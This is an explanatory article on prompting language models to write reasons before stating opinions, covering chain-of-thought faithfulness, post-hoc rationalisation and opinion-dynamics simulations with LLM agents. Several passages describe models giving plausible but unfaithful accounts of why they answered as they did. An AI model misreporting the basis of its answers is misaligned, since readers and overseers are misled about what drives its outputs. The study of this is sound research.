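# Asking language models to reason before stating an opinion, and what the stated reasons show

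## What does it mean to ask a model for its reasons before its opinion?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. Social scientists use these models to simulate people. They give the model a persona, which is a description of the person it should play, such as a retired homeowner in Ohio. Then they ask it a survey question and record the answer. This answer is a belief report, meaning a model's answer to a question about what it, or the person it plays, believes. It is usually a label such as "support" or a point on a scale. Researchers often require the model to write out its reasons before it answers, and then treat those reasons as the explanation for the answer. They do this, for example, in experiments where simulated people change one another's opinions.

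Reading the text that way treats three different claims as one: that writing the reasons changes the answer, that the reasons describe what caused the answer, and that they resemble the reasons real people have. Written reasons can change an answer without describing its causes, and they can read just like a real voter's reasons without changing the answer or describing its causes.

The order of reasons and answer matters because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and does not go back to revise earlier tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and a sampling rule picks one. Reasons can therefore affect the answer only if the model writes them first.

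### One question in three formats

Take the question "Would you support or oppose a block of affordable flats near your home?" In the direct answer format, the model gives the belief report and no reasons. In the label-first format it gives the belief report and then explains it, and in the reasoning-first format it writes its reasons before the belief report. Researchers usually enforce the format through structured output, a setting that makes the model fill named slots:

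```
Direct answer
{"answer_option": "Support"}

Label-first
{"answer_option": "Support",
 "reasoning": "Rents here have driven my children out of town."}

Reasoning-first
{"reasoning": "Rents here have driven my children out of town.",
 "answer_option": "Support"}
```

The reasoning field is where the model writes its reasons. The two-field layout at the bottom comes from *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight ways of getting survey answers from models. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, uses all three formats. Label-first and direct answers are similar but not identical. In the label-first format, the explanation can't affect the label because it comes afterward, but the instruction to explain can, because it is in the prompt.

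Models do not always fill in fields in the order the researcher lists them. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide has an example with the solution steps first and the final answer last. A user in the forum thread *Structured output JSON reorder in playground* quotes the company's rule that output follows the order of the keys in the researcher's specification. Google's documentation for its Gemini models once described a different default. According to a passage quoted in the 2025 thread *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, the system sorted fields alphabetically. Under that default, a researcher who listed "reasoning" before "answer_option" would still have received the answer first. A developer describes a similar problem in the thread *Output order in structured outputs*. The model filled in "reasoning" after "primary_categories", and renaming "reasoning"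 to "explanation" moved it to the front. Researchers can easily check which field came first by looking at the raw output.

### What the written reasons do to the probabilities

Write *x* for the prompt, *c* for the reasoning and *a* for the answer. In the reasoning-first format, the probability of an answer is

p(a | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

The sum runs over every text the model might write as its reasons. Each term multiplies the probability that the model writes that text, p(c | x), by the probability that it then gives the answer, p(a | x, c). For example, suppose the model writes about rents 70% of the time and about traffic 30% of the time. It answers "support" with probability 0.9 after writing about rents and 0.2 after writing about traffic. The overall probability of "support" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

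The direct format need not also give 0.69, because the model goes straight from a slightly different prompt to the label. The result could be 0.5 or 0.95. Only experiments can show whether the two formats differ for opinions. The label-first format reverses the order of the factors. The model draws *a* from the prompt, then draws a text *c* that fits both the prompt and the answer it has just given.

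The formula also gives a reason to run each persona more than once. Each run produces only one text, so a researcher who runs the homeowner once will probably see the answer that follows a paragraph about rents and miss the paragraph about traffic. Greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next token, has the same limitation. It also produces only one text, and the answer in that text may not be the one with the highest total probability.

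### Two routes from prompt to answer

The last factor in the formula, p(a | x, c), includes both the reasoning and the prompt, because the model still has the whole prompt as input when it writes the label. The prompt can therefore affect the answer by two routes, either through the written reasons or directly. If the prompt mentions that most of the neighbours oppose the flats, that remark can act by either route. Such a remark is a cue, a feature of the prompt that can affect the answer.

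Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, build an account of trustworthy reasoning on this picture. They ask that the written reasons have three properties:

- Sufficiency: the text alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In their notation the entropy H(A | C) is low. A paragraph that finds good points on both sides fails.
- Completeness: given the text, the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where P is the prompt. If the neighbours' view flips the label and leaves the text as it was, the text is incomplete.
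- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the text, so that altering the text alters the answer.

A text can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, a paragraph may fit the label perfectly without having helped produce it. A transcript alone therefore can't show whether the text was necessary for the answer, and testing that requires changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

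Jia and colleagues worked with arithmetic, mathematics and code repair, so their scheme needs some care when applied to opinions. Completeness is a demanding standard for a persona, because a profile may list a dozen attributes and the reasons may mention only two, while the other ten may still affect the label. Such reasons are incomplete by the definition, but calling them misleading seems harsh.

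More seriously, showing that the text changes the answer does not show that the text reports the causes of the answer. The neighbours' opposition might work entirely through the text, by making the model more likely to write about traffic than about rents. The paragraph about traffic would then produce "oppose", and it could be sufficient, complete and necessary, but a reader would not learn from it that the neighbours had influenced the answer.

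### Faithful reasons and plausible reasons

The usual terms for this distinction come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Reasons are plausible if a reader finds them convincing, and faithful if they accurately represent what produced the answer. Reasons can be either one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the dangerous ones are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

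Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people cannot test faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. Readers need an explanation because they cannot see how the model reached its answer, so their ratings measure how plausible the explanation is. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose assessing how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model and task, rather than simply judging it faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and some input will always expose a mismatch.

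In post-hoc rationalisation, a model writes reasons to support an answer that is already settled, so the reasons can be plausible but unfaithful. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe it as a selective reading of the evidence that arrives at a seemingly predetermined conclusion. It can happen even when the reasons come before the label, because the model's internal state may already fix the answer when the first sentence of reasons appears. An explanation that follows the label comes too late to have caused it, but might still describe the causes correctly.

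Faithful reasons are not necessarily good ones. Hase and Potts train models on prompts with cues such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. Their method rewards text that reports the professor's influence and does not penalise deferring to the professor. A simulated voter who opposes the flats "because everyone else does" may be reporting the reason faithfully, even if it is a poor one.

Unfaithful reasons are harder to notice when a model is giving an opinion. In arithmetic, if the written reasoning reaches 12 and the model then answers 15, something besides that reasoning produced the 15. An opinion has no answer key. "Support" and "oppose" are both permissible, and a paragraph that mentions high rents and heavy traffic leads about equally well to either, so the reader never sees a wrong answer that would prompt a second look at the reasoning. Survey data help only partly. They may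 show that a real homeowner with the same profile opposed the flats, which makes "support" a bad prediction, but they cannot show whether the paragraph about rents produced that prediction. Even an answer key would not be a proper test of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using one, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be as accurate as an explanation of a right one. It would still give researchers an easy warning that they lack when they study opinions.

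### What the basis of an answer can be

Asking whether reasons are faithful means asking about the basis of the answer, which doesn't require assuming that a model holds beliefs as people do. The homeowner's opinion need not have existed before the question was asked, or persist afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is, and found no standard definition. In practice, "basis" can refer to several things.

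The reason for a label can mean a part of the prompt, such as the persona's age or the remark about the neighbours. A researcher tests this by changing that part and checking whether the label changes. It can also mean an internal state, the numbers (activations) that the model computes as it processes the text. Researchers read these with a probe, a simple classifier trained to extract information from them, but finding information there does not prove that the model used it. Finally, it can mean the written reasons, which a researcher can edit or delete.

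These can both be true. The persona's age may set up an internal state that makes a sentence about traffic likely, and that sentence may then lead to "oppose". "I oppose it because of the traffic" is then accurate about the text but leaves out the age. Disputes over whether a model gave its "real" reasons often can't be resolved until it is clear which kind of reason is meant. Measurements alone do not settle the dispute. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that no one can observe the decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness uses a proxy with its own assumptions, and the verdicts can vary across tasks and models.

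### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

Camburu and colleagues trained models to write an explanation before an answer in 2018, according to Hase and Potts. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, credit the prompt technique to two papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues put worked examples into the prompt, and Kojima and colleagues added only the sentence "Let's think step by step." The step-by-step text that the model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. The technique was meant to improve accuracy on reasoning questions, and reading the chain of thought as an explanation of the answer goes beyond that purpose.

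Developers have since built the technique into training. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before answering even when the prompt does not ask for one. Many such models enclose the chain of thought between special markers and put the answer after the closing marker. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents this structure as a trace R followed by an answer A. An opinion study can therefore get a direct answer from a reasoning model only if the reasoning mode is off. Ahnert and colleagues note that reasoning models write open-ended text first under all of their formats, including those that ask for only a label.

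Reasoning mode often cannot be switched off in the strongest current models. Anthropic's *Thinking* guide lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that do not allow it. OpenAI does not allow it for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, nor does Google for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Even with the mode on, a model in Anthropic's adaptive setting may skip the chain of thought on a simple request, so it could reason before answering one short opinion question in a survey but not another.

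A reasoning field in the output of such a model is therefore a second text. If *h* stands for the chain of thought that came earlier, the formula becomes

p(a | x) = Σ_h Σ_c p(h | x) · p(c | x, h) · p(a | x, h, c)

The model may already have settled on its answer in *h*. If so, it writes the reasoning field after deciding, even though that field comes before the label. Both one-field and two-field formats then involve reasoning, so comparing them measures only the effect of the extra field. Researchers usually cannot check the field against *h*, because providers withhold *h*. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens, although they still occupy the model's context. Anthropic returns only a summary of the raw chain of thought, written by a different model, and Google's *Gemini thinking* guide also describes summaries of the raw thoughts. Recent Claude models may refuse prompts that try to get the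 internal reasoning into the visible reply.

Models without a reasoning mode, or with the mode off, can still reason when the prompt asks them not to. Ariel and colleagues told 29 openly available models to give only the final answer to grade-school maths questions and to show no working under any circumstances, but the models answered at length a third of the time. To force a direct answer, the researchers wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, with its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 percentage points from a chain of thought over answers it had only been asked to keep short, and 16.0 points over forced answers. These were questions of maths, logic and fact, and the rate of long answers may be quite different for opinion questions. If the reasoning mode is off, a structured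 output whose only field is "answer_option" prevents written reasoning about as well as forcing the answer does.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, and one closer to belief, by examining how models estimate the next toss after a series of earlier ones. The experimenters switched the reasoning mode off and on for two Qwen models, while a third model reasoned before every reply on one channel and answered directly on another. When answering directly, the models weighted a record of 64 tosses as if it contained only 17 to 30. After reasoning, they weighted it as if it contained 58 to 67, about what a count of the tosses would justify. When the prompt stated a rate but listed no tosses, the estimate after reasoning rested on the equivalent of 3 to 9 observations. Most opinion questions resemble this last case, since no number is given for how much a persona's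 age, party and neighbours should each count.

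## How do opinion-dynamics experiments use the reasons that agents write?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. Its classical models do without reasons. An opinion is a number, and a rule that the researcher has written down updates it. In the DeGroot model of 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions:

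x_k(t+1) = Σ_j w_kj · x_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is person *j*'s opinion at time *t*, w_kj is the weight that person *k* gives it, and *k*'s weights add up to 1. Suppose a homeowner's opinion is 0.2 on a scale from 0 (oppose the flats) to 1 (support them). She gives her own opinion a weight of 0.5 and those of two neighbours, at 0.6 and 1, a weight of 0.25 each. Her new opinion is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. If the network is well enough connected, everyone ends at the same number, an average of the starting opinions in which central people count for more. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people also stay partly attached to their initial opinion. In bounded-confidence models, they ignore opinions too far from their own, which can leave several clusters. In any of these models, the rule and the neighbours' numbers fully explain why the homeowner changed her mind.

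### Replacing the rule with a language model

When a language model plays each person, it receives the neighbours' messages in a prompt and writes a new text. Nobody has written down the rule that connects the messages to the new text, so researchers have to infer it from how the agents behave. They also need a way to turn text into a number.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested whether the hidden rule is close to DeGroot's. Twenty agents discussed subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and a separate model scored their texts. The agents converged, and their disagreement shrank about as fast as the theory predicts for each network. But when the researchers sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, DeGroot's formula predicted the right category 32% of the time, about as often as guessing.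 Agents drifted against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism even when most of them had started on the other side.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has had mixed results. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that He and colleagues found groups of agents largely consistent with it earlier that year. The model implies that opinions stay within the range of the starting opinions, and *Hidden Anchors* finds that this holds for some families of language models but not others. Some researchers have responded by using a known rule to revise each agent's belief instead of leaving the revision to the language model, as in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026).

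When the rule by which agents update their opinions is unknown, whether their written reasons can substitute for it depends on what else the experiment uses those reasons for.

### One time step in an early simulation

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, set a pattern that later work often follows. They ran ten agents on GPT-3.5 for 100 time steps. Each agent had a persona with a name, age, occupation, political leaning and initial belief, and the group discussed a claim such as "global warming is a conspiracy". One time step goes like this:

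1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. One of them writes a tweet that is supposed to reflect its honest belief about the claim.
3. The other reads the tweet and states its current honest belief in a reply that starts with "Reasoning:". The prompt tells it to think step by step.
4. A separate model, FLAN-T5-XXL, reads the reply and scores it from -2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive).
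5. The program adds the tweet to the writer's memory, and adds the tweet and the reply to the reader's. Both memories go into later prompts, either in full or as a running summary.

A classifier, rather than the agent, labels the opinion in each reply. Chuang and colleagues looked through a sample of replies and thought the classifier was more reliable than the agents' ratings of themselves. On 100 replies, the classifier's score matched the majority of three human raters 84% of the time.

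All 15 claims had a known answer, and the agents drifted towards it. The average final opinion was -1.33 when the claim was false and +0.52 when it was true. Even ten agents who all firmly believed at the start that global warming is a hoax ended at -1.3. Agents who exchanged no tweets and only answered the question ten times also moved towards the truth, so the drift did not need social influence.

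Chuang and colleagues then told the agents that they had confirmation bias. The strong version of the instruction told them to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss the rest. It raised the standard deviation of final opinions from 0.60 to 1.24 for false claims and from 0.66 to 1.52 for true ones. The researchers describe this as fragmentation, in line with the classical models. But the agents started with a standard deviation of 1.49, so for true claims the instruction mostly seems to have kept the group as divided as it was at the start.

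The stated reasons can be odd. In one reply with a score of +2, the agent writes that it strongly believes the scientific consensus on climate change, and that this fits its positive opinion of the theory that global warming is a hoax. It adds that "my confirmation bias may cause me to reinforce my existing belief". People rarely explain an opinion that way, but the agent may well be right about the cause, since the prompt did instruct it to show confirmation bias. The usual worry is that a plausible explanation doesn't reflect the real cause, whereas this one would be faithful but implausible.

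### Where the label stands

Later experiments often ask the agent to label its opinion, and many ask for the label before the reasons. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), each of 100 agents holds a stance and a reason of up to about 50 words. On each of ten turns, an agent reads the stances and reasons of five others, then completes a sentence that gives its stance first and its reason second. One topic was whether AI should have human rights. With GPT-4 in English, an average of 99 of the 100 agents ended at "absolutely must not give". When the program made agents much more likely to hear from others on their own side, especially more extreme ones, the group split 55 to 45 between the two extremes.

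In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), 140 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. An "Opponent" argues for its view, and a "Discussant" replies with the template "I <ACCEPT|REJECT|IGNORE> your stance because <argument>". If the Discussant accepts, its opinion moves one point towards the Opponent's on a seven-point scale. The Discussant gives its verdict before its argument, so the argument cannot have produced the verdict. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) uses the same two roles.

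Most of these groups came to agree with whatever statement they were given, whether it said the ship was the same or different. The exception was Llama groups in which most agents started out in strong disagreement. Cau and colleagues also used a classifier to find logical fallacies in the arguments. In groups that started with evenly spread opinions, Llama Discussants changed their opinion after 72% to 75% of fallacious arguments, which the researchers take as a sign that fallacies sway the agents. But these agents accepted nearly every opinion at a high rate, so the figure means little without the rate after sound arguments. Llama Discussants also often argued in circles, using the conclusion as a premise, perhaps because the template supplies the conclusion first.

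*On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) compared free-form answers with closed ones. Eighteen agents discussed whether an item should get full, partial or no funding, and after each exchange they either wrote a new opinion freely or picked one of the three options. With closed answers, nearly everyone settled on partial funding. Among set-ups that had not begun in consensus, all 20 simulations ended at partial funding in 83% of set-ups for Llama 3 and 97% for Mistral. Opinions varied more with free-form answers. When the item was "destructive bombs", many free-form agents raised ethical objections and cut the funding, while groups giving closed answers never moved towards no funding.

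The comparison cannot establish that writing reasons brings out moral concerns. An agent that writes freely can also name any percentage or decline to name one, and the next agent then reads something different. Either the wider choice of answers or the change in what the next agent reads could account for the extra variety.

### When only the reasons travel

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) gave the written reasons a larger role than any of these designs did. Twenty-five agents, all using one small open model, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the direction of a country's politics for ten rounds. Each reply gave, in this order, a stance on a seven-point scale, a confidence from 0 to 100, and two or three sentences of reasoning. The program logged the stance and confidence but did not show them to the agents. In the next round, each agent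 saw its persona, its starting belief, its own previous reasoning and its neighbours' reasoning.

The experiment also took each agent's opinion from its written reasoning. A separate model, Gemma-2-9B, assigned each text one of the seven labels without being shown which agent had written it or what stance that agent had declared. Its label matched a human annotator's on 62% of 1,473 texts and was within one step on 93%. Most of its errors were toward a more extreme opinion.

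The solo run is the most useful part of the design. For each group discussion, Fadel and colleagues also ran the same agents from the same first-round texts but showed each agent only its own earlier reasoning. Groups ended with less variance in their opinions than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side. But the solo agents lost variance too, by 44%. Without the solo runs, a researcher would have attributed the groups' whole loss of variance to social influence.

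| Condition | Average loss of variance by round 10 |
|---|---|
| Solo | 44% |
| Group, each agent reads about six others (small-world network) | 70% |
| Group, two loosely linked blocks | 82% |
| Group, everyone reads everyone | 86% |

Nearly all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. Part of it may reflect wording, because the first-round prompt told agents with strong stances to argue forcefully and concede nothing, and later prompts did not. The scorer rates opinions by their wording, so a calmer paragraph counts as a milder opinion. The agent then reads that paragraph in the next round as a record of its opinion.

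Each reply also contains a declared stance, so this experiment can show whether the stance and the text agree. Fadel and colleagues repeated their main analysis with the declared stances. Groups again lost more variance than solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. The groups' extra loss under the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across runs, although it had opposite signs in 8 of them. One result did depend on the measure used. Fully connected groups ended with clearly less variance than small-world groups in the scorer's ratings (p = 0.022) but not in the declared stances (p = 0.11).

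This comparison of whole runs supports the finding about groups, but it does not show how often a reply's declared stance matched the reasoning below it. Even if they always matched, that would not show that the reasoning led to the stance, because the agent wrote the stance first.

When rounds repeat, however, the reasons from round three are in the prompt for round four, so they can affect every later label from the agent and its neighbours.

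### Four jobs for the same text

An agent's text can do four different jobs in these experiments:

- Source of the score: a classifier reads the opinion from the text.
- Message: other agents read it.
- Memory: the program puts it into the same agent's later prompts.
- Explanation: the researcher reads it to learn why the agent holds its opinion.

The first three are part of the machinery, and the experiments divide them up differently:

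| Experiment | Where the score comes from | What other agents read | What the agent carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | A classifier's reading of the reply | A separate tweet | Tweets and replies |
| Ohagi | The declared stance | Stance and reason | Stance and reason |
| Cau and colleagues | The verdict before "because" | The Opponent's argument | The updated opinion |
| Fadel and colleagues | A scorer's reading of the reasoning | The reasoning | The reasoning |

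Scoring the text that agents write can miss opinion changes that another measure picks up. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), some agents tried to persuade others about policy statements. After each round, the researchers asked the other agents a separate multiple-choice question and computed a belief from the probabilities of its seven options. With one persuader, 53% of GPT-4o agents ended up on the persuader's side after moving at least a tenth of the scale in that direction, but only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal and 12.4% a softening. These percentages are not directly comparable, because an agent need not announce its change in every message, but a researcher who read only the messages would have missed much of the change.

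Agents' memory of earlier rounds also affects what they say. When Cisneros-Velarde let agents see their opinions from their previous two exchanges, the share of closed-answer set-ups that always ended in consensus on partial funding fell from 83% to 67% for Llama 3 and from 97% to 73% for Mistral. The agents seemed to be keeping their answers consistent with earlier ones. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), agents write a private justification before each post. They can see their earlier justifications, and the prompt encourages them to find new arguments and avoid repetition. A new reason in a later round may therefore reflect that instruction rather than a change in the basis for the agent's opinion.

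Agents' stated reasons need to be faithful only when they are used to explain the agents' opinions, and experiments sometimes assume that they are. Fadel and colleagues tried a strategy for preserving disagreement in which a judge model classified changes of opinion. A change counted as informed if the agent stated a reason, and as conformity if the agent followed the group. They did not check these judgements separately. An agent that followed the group and then wrote an argument for its new view could easily be classified as informed.

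Another of their strategies required agents to reason from their role, such as nurse or accountant, and ruled out agreement as a reason. This changed the texts a great deal, and a simple classifier could guess an agent's role from its reasoning 74% of the time, up from 18%. It changed the opinions much less, since at least 47 of the 108 groups still ended with all the agents that held a stance on the same side, compared with 53 before. The groups whose texts became more recognisable did not reliably keep more variance in opinion. Arguments may have persuaded the agents, or the agents may have followed the majority without being allowed to give that as a reason, and their stated reasons would look much the same in both cases.

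Ohagi tested whether the reasons matter by removing them from the prompts and the outputs, leaving only the stances. With GPT-4 and the weaker echo chamber, groups that had previously converged now split into two extremes in two out of three trials. Three trials are very few, but the result suggests that the reasons affected how opinions changed. It is harder to tell how, because each agent lost its neighbours' arguments, the record of its own argument and the task of writing a new one all at once. Only the last of these bears on whether asking for reasons changes an answer.

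Removing the reasons would be even less informative in the other designs. Without the written reply, Chuang and colleagues would have nothing to score and would have to use the self-ratings, which they trusted less. Without the reasoning, the agents in Fadel and colleagues' groups would have nothing to read from one another and would no longer be having a discussion. They could exchange labels instead, but reading "strongly against" 24 times is different from reading 24 arguments. To isolate the effect of writing reasons, an experiment has to hold the messages, memory and scoring fixed and change only whether the agent writes reasons before it answers.

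## Does writing reasons first change the opinion that is reported?

Writing reasons first often changes the reported opinion, but how much depends heavily on the model. The closest comparison is in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, which used a survey with no other agents and changed the response format while keeping the personas, questions and question order the same.

The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 14B, Phi-4 14B and Gemma 3 12B on 90 prompt sets each, five for every combination of three party identities, three kinds of housing tenure and two question orders. Each model answered every set once directly, once label-first and once reasoning-first. The comparison covers four questions, all answered on a scale from 1 to 4. Two are whether the persona would support an affordable-housing project an eighth of a mile from home and whether it would vote for that project in a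 referendum. The other two are the same questions about a project two miles away. Each format with reasons therefore gives 90 × 4 = 360 answers per model to compare with the direct ones.

| Model and format | Less supportive than direct | Same | More supportive than direct | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, label-first | 1.1% | 96.4% | 2.5% | +0.014 |
| Qwen, reasoning-first | 18.3% | 79.4% | 2.2% | -0.161 |
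| Phi, label-first | 12.5% | 79.4% | 8.1% | -0.044 |
| Phi, reasoning-first | 15.3% | 70.3% | 14.4% | -0.011 |
| Gemma, label-first | 0.8% | 98.6% | 0.6% | -0.003 |
| Gemma, reasoning-first | 35.3% | 64.7% | 0.0% | -0.356 |

Reasoning-first answers differed from direct ones in 20.6% of cases for Qwen, 29.7% for Phi and 35.3% for Gemma. All of Gemma's changes were towards less support, nearly always by one step. Reasoning first lowered Gemma's average support about two-fifths as much as moving the project from two miles away to an eighth of a mile did in the study's main survey, where the drop was 0.867 points.

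Nearly three in ten of Phi's answers changed, but the mean moved by only 0.011 because about 55 answers became less supportive and 52 became more supportive. A researcher who compared only averages would conclude that the format made no difference to Phi. The changes would matter in a simulated network, because neighbours react to individual answers.

### How much of the switching is noise?

The models sampled text at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers in two runs of the same format. The researchers did not run the direct format twice, so they could not measure how often this happens.

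The label-first runs offer a rough substitute, since they should differ from the direct ones only through chance or the instruction to explain. Subtracting the label-first rate from the reasoning-first rate gives a noise-adjusted switching rate:

- Qwen: 20.6 − 3.6 = 17.0 percentage points
- Phi: 29.7 − 20.6 = 9.1 points
- Gemma: 35.3 − 1.4 = 33.9 points

This assumes that chance and the instruction to explain have the same effect in both formats, and that switches from different sources simply add up. They don't quite. Take a question with two answers, and suppose the model answers "support" with probability *p* in the direct format and *q* in the reasoning-first format. A direct answer and a reasoning-first answer then differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and two direct answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

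(p − q)(2p − 1)

Subtracting noise can hide real effects in a model whose direct answers vary a lot. If the model always says "support" when answering directly and does so 60% of the time after reasoning, the result after subtraction is 0.4, which is the true change in probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the true change is again 0.4, but the result is 0.32. If the probability is 50% when the model answers directly, the result is zero no matter how much reasoning changes it. Gemma's 34 points are probably about right, but Phi's 9 could be too low.

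However, chance may not explain Phi's high label-first rate. In the main survey, Phi gave the same answer every time in at least half of the 27 combinations of party, tenure and support question. The instruction to explain may have changed its answers even when the explanation came second. Each run also covered all four questions, so an explanation of one answer could have been in the context when the model chose the next. If so, written reasons would have caused part of the label-first rate.

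The direction of the switches can be used to check for noise without any subtraction. Two runs of the same format are equally likely to differ in either direction, so noise should produce about as many moves up as down. Noise cannot plausibly explain Gemma's 127 moves down and none up, or Qwen's split of about 66 down and 8 up. Phi's near-even split could be noise or real effects in opposite directions.

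Answers vary between repeated runs by an amount that depends on the model and the question, so researchers can't use one model's variation to judge whether a change in another model's answers is noise. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs of the same respondent profiles at a temperature of 0.2. It measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On one of two outcomes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60. On the other outcome, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77.

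### Repeated answers and stronger opinions

In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for their own views, without giving them a persona. The questions covered 20 topics, from abortion to sport, with 12 to 38 questions per topic. Each model answered every question five times with a direct prompt and five times with a prompt that asked for reasoning first.

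Each answer has a score between -1 and 1. On a typical question, "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" are at the two ends, "agree" and "disagree" are half a point from the middle, and "neutral" is 0. For *k* valid answers with scores p₁ to p_k, the reliability of a question is

r = 1 − [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} |p_i − p_j| / 2

The measure r is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between all pairs of answers to the largest possible distance. If a model picks "agree" four times and "neutral" once, four of the ten pairs differ by 0.5, out of a possible 2, so r = 1 − (4 × 0.5 / 2) / 10 = 0.9. A refusal gets the imaginary score 0.5i, which is distinct from "neutral" and equally far from "agree" and "disagree".

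Reliability fell by 0.01 to 0.04 in nine of the ten models when they reasoned first. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, fell from 0.99 to 0.96. Only DeepSeek 2.5 rose, from 0.89 to 0.90. These changes are small. Reliability would fall by 0.03 if three in every ten questions went from perfect agreement to the four-to-one split in the example. But the changes suggest that reasoning-first answers are slightly noisier than label-first ones, so a noise allowance based on label-first answers may be a little too small.

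The reliability score only compares answers within one format, so a model could also be perfectly reliable in both formats and still give opposite answers in the two. Kour and colleagues' non-neutrality index is better evidence of whether the answers changed. It averages the strength of the answers, regardless of which side they favor, and counts refusals as 0.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning-first |
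|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The other five models moved by 0.03 or less. Writing reasons narrowed the range of the index across models, from 0.36–0.79 for direct answers to 0.44–0.69 after reasoning. It did not make models more opinionated or more moderate in general.

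The index can rise without any opinion becoming stronger. The GPT models often refused to answer the direct prompt but refused much less often after reasoning. A model that refuses 30% of questions and answers the rest with an average strength of 0.64 scores 0.45. If it then answers every question with the same average strength, it scores 0.64. But Qwen 2.5 72B rarely refused, so most of its rise must come from choosing "neutral" less often or choosing stronger answers.

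Both prompts also included a sample question about taxing high incomes, answered with a slight increase, but the reasoning prompt added a short paragraph that weighed public services against economic growth and concluded that a moderate increase "seems reasonable". Models that copied this style of reasoning might have drifted towards moderate answers, which would also fit the narrower range. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of asking for reasons and showing an example of good ones.

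### When the direct answer already contains reasoning

All these comparisons require direct answers that contain no written reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found that, on mathematics and logic questions, many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. They call the share of replies to such prompts that are longer than 16 tokens *w*. On grade-school maths, *w* averaged 43% across models and ranged from 0% to 100%. A language model that judged a sample of the replies found a reasoning step in 44% to 68% of the long ones, depending on the benchmark, and in at most 1% of the short ones.

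When a model writes reasons even though it was asked to answer directly, comparing its direct and reasoned answers understates the effect of reasoning. If a share *w* of its direct replies are long, and these behave like reasoned ones, the experiment measures only 1 − *w* of the full effect. Suppose writing reasons would change 30% of a model's answers, but the model already reasons in 43% of its direct replies. The measured change would then be about 0.57 × 30% = 17%. A model that never reasons unasked would show the full 30%, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that its opinions were easier to change.

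Ariel and colleagues found that the distortion was large enough to change how models ranked by their gain from chain-of-thought. When they used forced direct answers as the baseline instead of requested ones, about one pair of models in five swapped places. Of 20 published comparisons they checked, 16 had done nothing to stop the model from reasoning in the direct condition.

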